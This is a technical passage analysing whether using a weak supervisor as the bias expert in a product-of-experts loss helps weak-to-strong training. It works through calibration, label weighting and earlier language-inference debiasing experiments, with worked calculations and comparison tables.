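Large networks can usually fit every training label, and research on reweighted losses suggests that a discount then has little influence on the final model. Once the student has fitted a hard label well, the product loss on a two-class example is approximately

$$\frac{1-w_c}{w_c}\,e^{-m},$$

where *m* is the student's own log-odds for the labelled class. The supervisor's contribution has become a fixed weight on the example, 1/9 at confidence 0.9 and 1/99 at 0.99. The other factor keeps shrinking as the student's scores grow, and no fixed weight can stop it.

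Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, prove a result of this kind for linear classifiers. If some linear classifier can get every training label right, then class weights and constants added to the logits don't change the final direction of the trained classifier, which approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) includes a similar proof for gradient descent. Both results are for constants that are the same for every example in a class. The supervisor's $\log w_k$ varies between examples, so neither proof covers it directly, but the approximation above suggests the same outcome if the supervisor's probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

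Byrd and Lipton's *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found experimentally that weighting examples affects a deep network early in training, but that the effect diminishes over successive passes through the data if the network can separate the training classes. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation each restored some of the effect, but dropout did not.

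In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) show how such weights affect learning before training converges. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. With the standard loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With extra weight on the rare digits, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training reach the same end result and differ only in the order of learning.

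With the weak supervisor as the bias expert, the discount therefore mostly changes the order in which the student fits the weak labels. The student fits low-confidence labels sooner and high-confidence ones later, and it fits all of them if training continues long enough.

### Correction across examples

The loss on a single example does not favour the truth over the supervisor's answer, so any correction of the supervisor's errors has to come from the student's tendency to treat similar inputs alike.

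Suppose ten inputs look the same to the student, so it must give them all the same answer. The true class is A for all ten, but the supervisor labels eight of them A and two B, each with confidence 0.7. With hard labels, the student's probability for A ends at 0.8 under ordinary training and about 0.73 under the product loss. Both students answer A on all ten inputs and so correct the two mistakes, which means the product loss adds nothing to the correction. With soft labels, ordinary training ends at 0.62 for A, which also corrects the mistakes, but the product loss ends at 0.5. A uniform answer minimizes the product loss on each input separately, so the majority of A labels doesn't move the student toward A.

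Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a more realistic version with hard labels and ordinary training. Each input in their model contains an easy signal, a hard signal or both, plus noise. The weak model is linear and can only guess on inputs that have just the hard signal. On inputs with both, it can use the easy signal, so a student trained on its labels can learn to associate the hard signal with the right class. The student can then apply what it learned to inputs where the weak model was guessing. With plenty of data, the student reaches nearly zero test error while its predictions still differ from a sizeable share of its training labels. If training continues until the student fits all the labels, test error returns to about the weak model's level.

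When training stops also matters in other settings. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study students that predict numbers and train with squared error. Training reduces the error from what the student hasn't yet learned about the target, but increases the error from copying the teacher's particular flaws. Without early stopping, the student reproduces the teacher. With the best stopping time, its error can fall to roughly the square of the teacher's, so on a scale where the target has size 1, a teacher error of 0.1 allows a student error of about 0.01. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a student that already has a hard skill from pretraining and learns an easier, specialised one from the teacher. The student can end up with both skills, but too much training on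 the teacher's labels can make it forget the hard one. None of these analyses includes the product loss.

### When the assumptions fail

The results for single examples depend on three assumptions, and the soft-label result needs fewer of them than the hard-label result does.

One condition is full support, meaning that the supervisor gives every class some probability. If it gives a class exactly zero, the product is zero too, and with soft or hard labels that class's logit receives no gradient. A supervisor that is completely certain of its label therefore leaves the student's answer unchanged, right or wrong. Experiments with cheating features that reveal the label come close to this limit. Real supervisors rarely output exact zeros, but at a confidence of 0.9999 an undecided student receives a gradient of only 0.0001, which would barely change it over a training run of normal length.

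The copying result for hard labels also requires enough capacity to fit each label separately. A smaller or more constrained student has to compromise between examples, as in the group of ten, and the discount can then affect the final model by changing how much each example counts. Even a student that has memorised every wrong label needn't repeat the mistakes on new inputs. Oh and colleagues prove that when data are scarcer, a student can fit all of its weak labels and still generalise almost perfectly, although with too little data it does badly. With soft labels, limited capacity doesn't keep the student from reaching a uniform answer, because almost any classifier can represent one, for instance by setting the weights of its output layer to zero.

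The last assumption is that training runs to convergence, but fine-tuning often stops well before that. With soft labels, stopping early only limits how much the student forgets. With hard labels it can make a real difference, because the student may have learned the general pattern in the labels before it learns to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. The discount could then improve on ordinary training if it delayed the wrong labels more than the right ones. But the discount depends on the supervisor's confidence and the student's current answer, and a supervisor is usually more confident where it is right, which would tend to delay the right labels more.

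## How the discount changes the mix of right and wrong labels

If the discount delays right labels more than wrong ones, wrong labels make up a larger share of the training signal. The size of this effect depends on how closely the supervisor's confidence follows its accuracy.

### One minus confidence as a weight

With hard labels, the gradient for an undecided student is 1 − *c*, where *c* is the supervisor's confidence, so early in training the product loss acts like ordinary training with each example weighted by 1 − *c*. The weights lose most of their influence over a long run, but weak-to-strong training often has to be short. On chat preferences, Burns and colleagues found that students much stronger than their supervisors often reached their best accuracy and began to get worse well before seeing all the data once.

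Clark and colleagues' baseline uses the same kind of weight, which is one minus the bias expert's probability for the correct label. That weight approaches 1 when the expert is confidently wrong. A weak supervisor's own label is always the class to which it gives the highest probability, so in a two-class task the weight can't exceed 0.5. It is nearest 0.5 where the supervisor is close to guessing.

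A short calculation, new here and not a published result, gives the effect on label quality. Let *e* be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and let E stand for the average over the training examples. The weighted error rate, meaning the share of the total weight that falls on wrong labels, differs from the plain error rate by

$$
\frac{E[(1-c)\,e]}{E[1-c]}-E[e]
=\frac{E[(1-c)\,e]-E[1-c]\,E[e]}{E[1-c]}
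=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(1-c,\;e)}{E[1-c]}.
$$

The denominator is positive, so the covariance determines the sign of the change. If the supervisor is less confident on average in its wrong labels than in its right ones, the covariance is positive and the discount shifts the mix toward wrong labels. The discount helps only if the supervisor is, on average, more confident in its wrong labels than in its right ones.

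For a calibrated supervisor the covariance takes a simple form. A label with confidence *c* is wrong with probability 1 − *c*, so the covariance equals the variance of *c*, and the average of 1 − *c* equals the plain error rate. The error rate therefore rises by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\text{plain error rate}}.$$

This can't be negative, and it is zero only if the supervisor has the same confidence in every label. The more a calibrated supervisor's confidence varies, the more damage the discount does.

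### A calibrated supervisor

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calibrated supervisor labels a two-class dataset at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Labels that are right | Share of labels | Weight per label | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% | 0.05 | 18.8% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 25% | 0.25 | 39.1% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 15% | 0.45 | 42.2% |

84% of the labels are right, but they have only 70.3% of the weight, so weighting nearly doubles the error rate, from 16% to 29.7%. Labels that are confident and right make up 57% of the data but only 17.8% of the weight. The least confident group, in which the supervisor does little better than chance, has the largest share of the weight.

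The weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 54% of the actual sample size, so an average over 1,000 weighted labels is about as stable as an average over 540 equally weighted ones.

The discount can also let a minority of wrong labels outweigh the right ones, which stops the student from correcting mistakes across similar inputs. Suppose ten reviews look the same to the student. Seven contain a word that the supervisor knows well, and it labels them correctly with confidence 0.95. The other three lack that word, and it labels them incorrectly with confidence 0.55. In ordinary training, an undecided student moves toward the right class, and its probability for that class ends at 0.7. With the product loss, the seven right labels initially push with a combined force of 7 × 0.05 = 0.35, and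 the three wrong ones with 3 × 0.45 = 1.35. The student therefore moves toward the wrong class from the first step, and its probability for the right class ends at about 0.30.

### Relief from confident errors

A defender of the proposal could answer that its purpose is to keep a supervisor's confident, systematic mistakes from training a strong student to give wrong answers where it can often already give the right ones, not to improve the average label. Burns and colleagues provide some support for this view. They found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did.

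The discount does relieve this pressure, and it leaves the student freest to disagree with the labels the supervisor is most confident in. Suppose the student gives the supervisor's label a probability of 0.05. In ordinary training, the push toward the label is 0.95. With the product loss, it falls to 0.50 if the supervisor's confidence is 0.95, but only to 0.94 if its confidence is 0.55.

For a given student prediction, right and wrong labels with the same confidence get the same discount. At confidence 0.95, a calibrated supervisor gives nineteen right labels for each wrong one, so discounting the wrong label also reduces the influence of the nineteen right ones.

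The mix gets worse once the student has learned to predict the true classes. Take a hundred labels with confidence 0.95, of which 95 are right, and a student that gives the true class 0.95 on every one of these inputs. In ordinary training, the right labels exert a total push of 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 and the wrong ones 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. If the student treats the inputs alike, these cancel and its predictions don't change. The product loss cuts the wrong labels' total by about half, to 2.5, but it cuts the right labels' total to about 0.26, because both models already give those labels high probability. The wrong labels now account for 90% of the push, and the student's probability for the true class falls to about 0.83. It still gives the right answers, but with less margin.

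A team that wants only to protect what the student knows could do something simpler, such as halving the learning rate. That would reduce the push from those five wrong labels by as much as the product loss does, without changing their weight relative to the right ones. It would also reduce the push from low-confidence labels, which are wrong more often and which the product loss leaves almost at full strength when the student disagrees with them.

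### When the discount would improve the labels

The discount improves the mix only if the supervisor is wrong more often when it is more confident. If the three groups in the table instead had error rates of 30% at confidence 0.95, 25% at 0.75 and 20% at 0.55, then 72.8% of the labels would be right, and the discount would raise this to 76.2% by weight. That is a gain of 3.4 points, compared with a loss of 13.7 points in the calibrated example, and the effective sample shrinks by the same amount in both cases.

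This result requires the supervisor to be right 80% of the time when it is almost undecided and only 70% of the time when it is almost certain. Overconfidence alone would not produce it. If the error rate were 25% in all three groups, the supervisor would be far too confident in the top group, but the discount would leave the accuracy at 75%. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 offer evidence on whether real models are less accurate when they are more confident.

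Most of these studies find more errors at low confidence. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had weak models answer each maths question ten times, and measured confidence as the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. The weak labels became steadily more accurate as confidence rose. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a language model judged which of two stories was more like a third. It agreed with human annotators on 92.8% of the 69 cases where it reported the highest confidence, and about as often as chance where it reported a 2 or 3 out of 5. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) finds the same tendency in a language-inference task, although the models were often confidently wrong on especially difficult constructions. These included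 pairs of similar-looking sentences in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis, much like the pairs in HANS.

The strength of this tendency depends on the task. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, in four languages. On reading comprehension and topic classification, errors became clearly less common as confidence rose. On a set of academic questions, the error rate stayed high and fairly flat. Even in the most confident fifth of those answers, the three models were wrong 63%, 77% and 86% of the time.

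Llama 3.2 was wrong on 86% of its most confident answers, compared with 85.2% of these questions overall. This is the closest result in these studies to the reversed example, but the difference is only about one point, and nobody would choose a supervisor that gets six questions in seven wrong. The other two models were wrong less often on their most confident answers than they were overall.

Confidence is also a poor guide to correctness when a model lacks a fact it needs. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on questions that depend on a definition it did not have. A randomly chosen wrong answer had lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. Right answers still tended to have slightly higher confidence, as usual, so a discount would probably do a little harm here and no good. A second model's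 confidence was similarly uninformative without the definition, but was a good indicator of its errors once the model had the definition.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, report an equally loose connection in weak-to-strong training. They trained eight students on multiple-choice questions, using either randomly chosen weak labels or those the teacher was most confident in. Students' average accuracy differed by at most 0.4 points between the two. When they gave the teacher five worked examples before measuring its confidence, choosing by confidence beat random choice by 0.4 to 3.2 points. This suggests that confidence is a better guide once a supervisor has been given examples of the task, as fine-tuned supervisors have. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, got better students by giving confident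 labels more weight, the opposite of what the discount does.

Two studies add support to the worry about confident blind spots. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined 3,019 short answers that a language model running on a personal device gave with high confidence, and 2,161 of them were wrong. That is a much higher error rate than the top group's in the reversed example, but it does not establish a reversal, because the study's less confident answers are not included and may have been worse still. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, tested whether confident errors are fragile. On true-or-false factual questions, the models' internal states were not clearly more sensitive to small changes when a confident answer was wrong than when it was right. Some confident errors may therefore be as stable as correct answers, and hard to find by rewording the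 question.

Osooli and colleagues use "blind spot" in the opposite sense, to mean an example on which the weak model is uncertain while the strong model, after training, is confidently wrong. Their definition deliberately leaves out cases in which both models make the same confident mistake. They compared four training pipelines on two datasets of human preferences. Blind spots accounted for 0.2% to 16.2% of the strong model's errors in seven of the eight resulting settings, and for 45.7% in the other. They were most common where the strong model's confidence varied most (a rank correlation of 0.93), but Osooli and colleagues call this result exploratory because it rests on eight data points.

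These figures show that a strong student can be badly wrong on examples where its supervisor is unsure, and the discount gives the supervisor's labels the most weight on those examples. But the study measured errors on held-out examples, so it can't show that uncertain labels caused them. The figures also don't measure how often a supervisor is confidently wrong.

A reversal across a whole training set therefore looks unlikely for a supervisor good enough to be worth using. It is quite plausible within one kind of input, such as sentences with a misleading surface form. But the discount applies to every label, so a gain on a small group of inputs has to outweigh the loss on all the other inputs.

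### Hard examples with unreliable labels

Low-confidence examples also tend to be hard, and a student may need hard examples. Shi and colleagues trained only on labels above a confidence threshold, and found that raising the threshold helped up to a point and then hurt. As the threshold rose, the average difficulty of the remaining maths questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

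To fix this, they brought back the discarded questions with new answers from the partly trained student, keeping only the answers it gave consistently. This raised accuracy on grade-school maths by 0.7 to 1.9 points. When they kept all the student's new answers, accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.2 points. The hard questions helped only when their labels were reliable. The product loss gives such questions more weight but keeps the supervisor's original answers.

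*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) already described the conflict between favouring hard examples and avoiding bad labels. It notes that methods for noisy labels favour examples with a small loss, which are more likely to have correct labels, while methods for rare classes favour examples with a large loss. The paper resolves the conflict by using a small set of clean examples to adjust the weights during training.

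*Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (Ahn and Yun, 2022) tested the effect of having both a misleading cue and wrong labels in a dataset. In one experiment, the task was to recognise coloured handwritten digits. The colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images, so a model could succeed by looking at colour alone. Ahn and Yun then replaced 10% of the labels with random ones and measured accuracy on test images in which colour was no help.

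Ordinary training reached 39.2%. Three of the four debiasing methods did worse:

| Training method | Coloured digits | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.2% | 25.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 29.9% | 24.5% |
| Disen | 31.5% | 22.5% |
| EIIL | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.2% | 23.8% |

Learning from Failure gives more weight to examples on which a biased model has a large loss. Just Train Twice repeats the examples that a first model gets wrong, and it was the only one of the four methods to help on the digits. On the photographs, where the misleading cue was a type of image corruption such as blur, all four did worse than ordinary training. Ahn and Yun attribute the failures to how these methods choose hard examples. A biased model's prediction differs from the label both when a digit has an unusual colour and when the label is wrong, so a method that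 selects examples by this difference emphasizes both kinds.

They had more success with a weight that depends only on how uncertain the biased model is, not on the label. Combined with a loss designed for noisy labels, it reached 91.8% on the digits. This seems at first to favour the supervisor's discount because, when the supervisor made the label, the discount also depends only on uncertainty. In a two-class task, the two weights rank the examples in the same order.

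The difference comes from the source of the wrong labels. Ahn and Yun replaced labels at random, so an image that confused the biased model was no more likely than any other to have a wrong label. The covariance between weight and error was therefore close to zero, and they could give more weight to the unusual images without also giving more weight to mistakes. A weak supervisor's wrong labels are its own mistakes, which are usually more common where it is uncertain.

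## What happened in language inference when bias experts were very accurate

When a weak supervisor is the bias expert for its own hard labels, it agrees with all of them. The nearest published evidence comes from experiments between 2019 and 2022 in which the expert predicted human labels unusually well. These experiments show what happens to a main model as its expert accounts for more of the labels. Because the human labels were mostly correct, the experiments can't show how well a student would learn from weak labels. The main models are also old and small by current standards, with at most 110 million parameters.

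### Accuracy lost to better experts

He and colleagues trained three experts on SNLI. The first was a BERT model that received only the hypothesis. The second used hand-made features, such as which words the two sentences share and whether the hypothesis contains "not". The third was a bag-of-words model, which adds up the word vectors in each sentence, so it uses both sentences but not their word order.

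They combined each expert with three main models. BERT was the only one with large-scale language pretraining. ESIM reads both sentences in order and aligns their words, while Decomposable Attention compares the words without using their order. These are the accuracies on SNLI's ordinary test set:

| Expert | Expert alone | BERT | ESIM | Decomposable Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 90.8% | 88.0% | 85.3% |
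| Hypothesis only | 61.8% | 89.8% | 86.3% | 83.9% |
| Hand-made features | 76.7% | 86.5% | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Bag of words | 81.2% | 84.7% | 62.3% | 62.6% |

All three main models lost more accuracy as the expert got better. With the bag-of-words expert, ESIM ended up 19 points less accurate than the expert itself. The pattern was the same on MNLI, where ESIM lost 9.2 points with the hand-made expert (65.4% accurate), 9.3 with the bag-of-words expert (66.1%), and 3.1 with the hypothesis-only expert (52.5%).

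He and colleagues expected performance to drop somewhat, but they suspect that the bag-of-words expert removes useful information. A list of words partly determines what a sentence means, and training rewards the main model little for learning what the expert already captures. Decomposable Attention has little else to learn, since it ignores word order too. BERT can learn much more than the expert did, which may be why it lost only 6 points. A modern pretrained student might lose even less.

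The better experts weren't always better at removing the bias, either. On HANS, He and colleagues measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall, for the non-entailment class. These are BERT's scores on the three kinds of overlap:

| Expert | Any shared words | Unbroken run of words | Complete phrase or clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Hypothesis only | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
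| Bag of words | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Hand-made features | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

The hand-made expert did best on two of the three, although it was slightly less accurate on MNLI than the bag-of-words expert. He et al. credit its design, which targets word overlap. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) similarly finds, for image classification, that debiasing depends on how thoroughly the biased model overfits to the bias.

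### Students that learned the opposite of the expert

He and colleagues also tried the cruder method of deleting every training example that the expert got right and training normally on the rest. BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell to 71.2% with the hypothesis-only expert, 46.3% with the hand-made expert and 35.8% with the bag-of-words expert. ESIM reached only 22.2% with the bag-of-words expert, well below the third that random guessing would get.

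If the bag-of-words expert was about as accurate on the training data as on the test data, roughly 100,000 of the 549,000 training pairs were left, and these were the pairs whose words suggest the wrong label. A model trained on them can learn to avoid whichever label the words suggest. On ordinary pairs that label is usually right, so avoiding it can push the score below chance, which a shortage of data can't do.

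BERT's results on HANS are consistent with this. After training on the MNLI pairs that the bag-of-words model got wrong, BERT had an F1 of 66.4 for non-entailment and 5.4 for entailment on the shared-words test. A model that always answered "non-entailment" would score 66.7 and 0.

The product loss doesn't delete any examples, but it can have the same effect as deleting them. Sanh and colleagues' expert was a small language model that takes both sentences as input. They started with TinyBERT, which has about 4 million parameters and got 67% accuracy on MNLI. They categorized 1,000 training pairs on which it was confidently wrong. In 43% it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation word, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment for sentences with many words in common. Training on these pairs pushes the main model away from the shortcuts.

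They later repeated the experiment with larger experts, up to a BERT model with 41.4 million parameters:

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed pairs | HANS, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT expert alone | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT with TinyBERT as expert | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT with the largest expert | 28% | 3% | 97% |

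With TinyBERT, the main model gained about 30 points on the non-entailed pairs and lost 17 on the entailed ones, so its average over the two halves of HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, but it lost 3 points on MNLI. The product-trained model's HANS scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points.

The trade-off was worse on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. F1 on the ordinary data fell from 88.7 to 83.1. On two test sets with misleading sentences added to the passages, F1 rose from 54.0 to 54.9 on one and fell from 58.8 to 58.4 on the other. TinyBERT's own F1 was only 41.1, so a bias expert doesn't have to be very accurate to lower performance on ordinary data. Sanh and colleagues suggest that TinyBERT had learned more useful information on this task, and that removing all of it may be a mistake.

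The model in the last row of the table answered "non-entailment" to nearly every HANS pair. It therefore got 97% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 3% of the entailed ones, and its average over HANS was 50%, the same as guessing. Its 28% accuracy on MNLI is below chance.

Sanh and colleagues attribute the collapse to a change in the mix of examples. A larger expert has a lower loss and is more confident, so it is confidently right more often, and the average example gives the main model a smaller gradient. The expert is confidently wrong on fewer examples, but each of these still produces a large gradient. They resemble the non-entailed half of HANS, and learning from them lowers ordinary accuracy.

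A few such examples can push a model below chance, as an invented case shows. Suppose a two-class task includes a hundred examples that the main model can't tell apart. The expert gives one class a probability of 0.99 on all of them, and the human label agrees on 90. If the main model starts at 0.5 for each class, the 90 agreeing labels push it toward the expert's class with a total force of 90 × 0.01 = 0.9, while the other ten push it away with 10 × 0.99 = 9.9. By the end of training, the main model gives the expert's class a probability of about 0.08, so it picks the other class and gets 90 of the hundred wrong.

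If the expert's confidence had been 0.90, matching its accuracy, the two forces would both have been 9 and the main model would have stayed undecided. In this example, the main model becomes systematically wrong, rather than undecided, only when the expert is overconfident. This agrees with the theorem of Xiong and colleagues, and overconfidence is a plausible cause of the 28%, though there could be others.

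### Large experts that did little damage

Large experts do not always cause the collapse seen in the capacity sweep. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) used an expert as large as the main model, BERT with 110 million parameters. The main model's MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 80.7%, and its HANS accuracy rose from 61.5% to 68.5%.

Utama and colleagues deliberately limited the expert's training. For MNLI, they trained it on only 2,000 pairs, for three passes, and then used its predictions on training pairs it had never seen. They chose these settings so that it would get 60% to 70% of the unseen pairs right, with confidence above 0.9 on more than 90% of its predictions. Such an expert is badly overconfident, but the many examples it gets wrong remain useful for training the main model. Even so, the main model scored 2.2 points lower on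 MNLI than one whose expert targeted word overlap alone. Utama and colleagues think their expert captured several biases at once and so took more of the training data out of use.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* that larger experts mostly lowered the main model's score less than smaller ones did. They trained each expert only on MNLI pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The main model scored 83.8% with no expert, 80.0% with the smallest BERT as expert and 82.7% with an expert of its own size. But the larger expert also reduced the bias less. On non-entailment pairs with complete overlap, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 45.3% with the smallest expert and to 37.8% with the largest.

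An expert trained on such a narrow set of pairs, however large the expert is, has probably learned little about the rest of the task. By contrast, the largest expert in the capacity sweep had trained on all of MNLI. Google's *BERT Miniatures*, a page of results for small BERT models, lists an accuracy of 80.0% for a model of that size and 70.2% for TinyBERT. These figures come from Google's training runs, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest the collapse happened with an expert about 5 points less accurate than the main model.

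The bias expert probably agreed with more than 80% of the labels during the main model's training, because it had already trained on the same pairs. Clark and colleagues mention this risk in a footnote and advise keeping the expert from overfitting, though they add that most experts are too simple for it to be a problem. A team would need to know how often the expert agrees with the main model's training labels and how confident it is when it does, which can't be determined from its parameter count or its accuracy on a test set.

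### Right answers for different reasons

Clark and colleagues warned in 2019 that discounting the examples the expert does well on "effectively reduces the amount of training data". They would have preferred to make the main model solve those examples in a different way from the expert. They suspected this would require controlling how a model solves individual examples, which multiplying output probabilities doesn't do.

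Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tried to measure how much of the discounted data is worth keeping. Discounting an example makes sense if the main model would solve it the same way as the expert. They tested whether this was so on MNLI and FEVER, with an ordinarily trained BERT as the main model. The experts were TinyBERT and a BERT model given only the hypothesis or claim.

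For each example that both models got right, they removed one word at a time and recorded how much the score of the correct class changed. They then used the similarity between the two models' lists of word effects to judge whether the models relied on the same words. To set the cut-off, two annotators compared the lists by eye for 1,000 examples. The similarity measure matched the annotators' judgements well, scoring an example they had called similar above one they had called different in at least 92% of comparisons.

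On MNLI, the main model and the bias expert relied on different words in about 32% of the examples that both got right, regardless of which expert was used. On FEVER, the share was about a third with the claim-only expert and close to half with TinyBERT. In one MNLI example, both models correctly predicted contradiction, but the expert relied mostly on the word "never". The main model used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis, which is much closer to how a person would explain the answer.

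Amirkhani and Pilehvar call the discounting of such examples "an unnecessary waste of training data". With TinyBERT as the expert on MNLI, these examples make up about a fifth of the whole validation set. The waste is probably smaller than that, because a main model that relies on different words from the expert may still be using another bias, as Amirkhani and Pilehvar point out. *Guide the Learner* (2023) builds on their finding with a version of the product method that also compares which words the two models rely on.

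A weak supervisor would raise the same problem on a larger scale. It may be right on 80% or 90% of the data, and many of those labels might have helped a strong student strengthen a better way of reaching the answer.

### From a very accurate expert to one that is never wrong

The experiments in which the bias expert came closest to perfect agreement with the training labels used artificial cues. He et al. added a leak to SNLI by putting a label's name and the word "and" before each hypothesis. In the training data, the named label was correct with a fixed probability, called the cheating rate, and was otherwise random. In the test data, it was always random. At a cheating rate of 0.9, ordinary training lost about 20 points compared with training without the leak. The product method with a hypothesis-only expert never lost more than about 5 points.

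They also considered an ideal expert, which assigns probability 1 to the correct label where the leak is real and equal probability to all three labels elsewhere. With this expert, the product loss amounts to deleting the leaked examples. When He and colleagues tried this deletion, it did better than ordinary training in every case. Accuracy still fell at high cheating rates because few examples remained. At a rate of 0.9, only about 55,000 of SNLI's training pairs would be left.

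Deleting the same share of the data with a bag-of-words expert would have badly damaged training. The leak has nothing to do with the sentences, so it leaves a random sample of the task, whereas a bag-of-words expert is right because of what the sentences contain, so it leaves a distorted sample. A weak supervisor would also leave a distorted sample, for the same reason.

Sanh and colleagues ran a similar test on 20,000 MNLI pairs, each with a leaked label that was correct in a set share of the pairs and wrong in the rest. The product method held up better than ordinary training once most of the leaked labels were correct, but its accuracy also fell as the share approached 100%. They describe this as a "few-shot regime" because the main model has very few examples left with a wrong leaked label. At 99%, there would be 200.

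A bias expert with 100% accuracy on the training labels leaves no examples that it gets wrong. This is the case when a weak supervisor is the expert and the training labels are its own hard labels, however inaccurate it is. The cruder method of deleting every example the expert gets right would then delete the entire dataset.

Using the weak supervisor as the bias expert therefore also reduces the training signal, though not to zero, because real supervisors are rarely certain. It should not cause a similar fall to 28%, because a main model can only learn to contradict its expert from labels that contradict the expert, and here the labels come from the expert itself. The gains on HANS also came from labels that contradicted the expert, so they give no reason to expect similar gains here.

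## Softening the discount while keeping the supervisor as expert

Researchers in language inference had already run into the problem of losing useful training signal, and they developed four ways to reduce it: weakening the expert during training, adding some ordinary cross-entropy, calibrating the expert, and making its weight trainable. A team could apply any of these with its weak supervisor as the expert, but their developers assumed that the labels came from a source other than the expert. The calculations below, for a supervisor that produced the labels itself, are new and use invented numbers.

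### Weakening the expert during training

Utama and colleagues call their method annealing. They raise each of the expert's probabilities to a power *a* and rescale the results to sum to one:

$$b_k \;\rightarrow\; \frac{b_k^{\,a}}{\sum_j b_j^{\,a}}.$$

A power of *a* = 1 leaves the expert unchanged, and a power of 0 makes it uniform, which restores ordinary training. Powers in between preserve the expert's ranking of the classes but make it less confident. In a two-class task, for example, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75 at *a* = 0.5. The power starts at 1 and falls linearly to a chosen minimum at the last training step. Utama and colleagues set the minimum to 0.8.

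On MNLI, annealing raised the product-trained model's accuracy from 80.7% to 81.9%, closing about a third of the gap to ordinary training's 84.5%. Accuracy on HANS fell from 68.5% to 66.8%, still well above the 61.5% from ordinary training.

They also tried lower minimums on a duplicate-question detection task, using example weights instead of the product. The lower the minimum, the worse the model did on test pairs designed to defeat a word-overlap shortcut. At a minimum of 0, its performance fell to the baseline. The discount started at full strength, but the model still learned the shortcut once the discount was gone.

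Now suppose the supervisor provides soft labels *w* and also serves as the annealed expert. The best student is the label distribution divided by the expert's, so

$$p^* \propto \frac{w}{w^{a}} = w^{\,1-a}.$$

If the supervisor gives a class 0.9 in a two-class task, the student ends at 0.9 when the power *a* is 0, 0.75 when it is 0.5, 0.5 when it is 1, and 0.25 when it is 1.5. At Utama and colleagues' minimum of 0.8, it would end at about 0.61. For powers between 0 and 1, the student is less confident than the supervisor but has the same top choice on every input. Above 1, it ranks the classes in reverse, even where the supervisor is right.

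Mathew recommends an exponent of 1.5, but that exponent sets a weight on the ordinary loss, so it would not reverse the student's answers. The paper's chart comparing exponents shows simulated results, so it is not evidence for 1.5.

An earlier method, from *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), uses the same formula as the flattened copy. It trains a teacher on human labels, raises the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β, where β is a separate bias expert's probability for the correct label, and trains the main model to match the result. The teacher's predictions therefore become less confident where the cue works and stay almost unchanged where it misleads. With a word-overlap expert, HANS accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, and MNLI accuracy stayed at 84.3%.

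That selectivity comes from comparing the expert with human labels. If one supervisor served as teacher, expert and labeller, β would be its confidence. In a two-class task, no flattened label would give either class a probability above 0.57, and the top choice would never change.

With hard labels, the student still ends up copying the supervisor, whatever the power. Annealing the power only makes confident labels count for more as training goes on. At confidence 0.9, the push on an undecided student grows from 0.10 to 0.15 as the power falls from 1 to 0.8. The drawback is that this increase comes late in training, when a student that has learned the general pattern may start to fit the supervisor's individual mistakes.

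### Adding ordinary cross-entropy

Sanh and colleagues keep the expert at full strength and add ordinary cross-entropy to the product loss, with a weight of 0.3. With TinyBERT as the expert, the results were:

| Training | MNLI | HANS, entailed pairs | HANS, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| Product loss | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| Both losses | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

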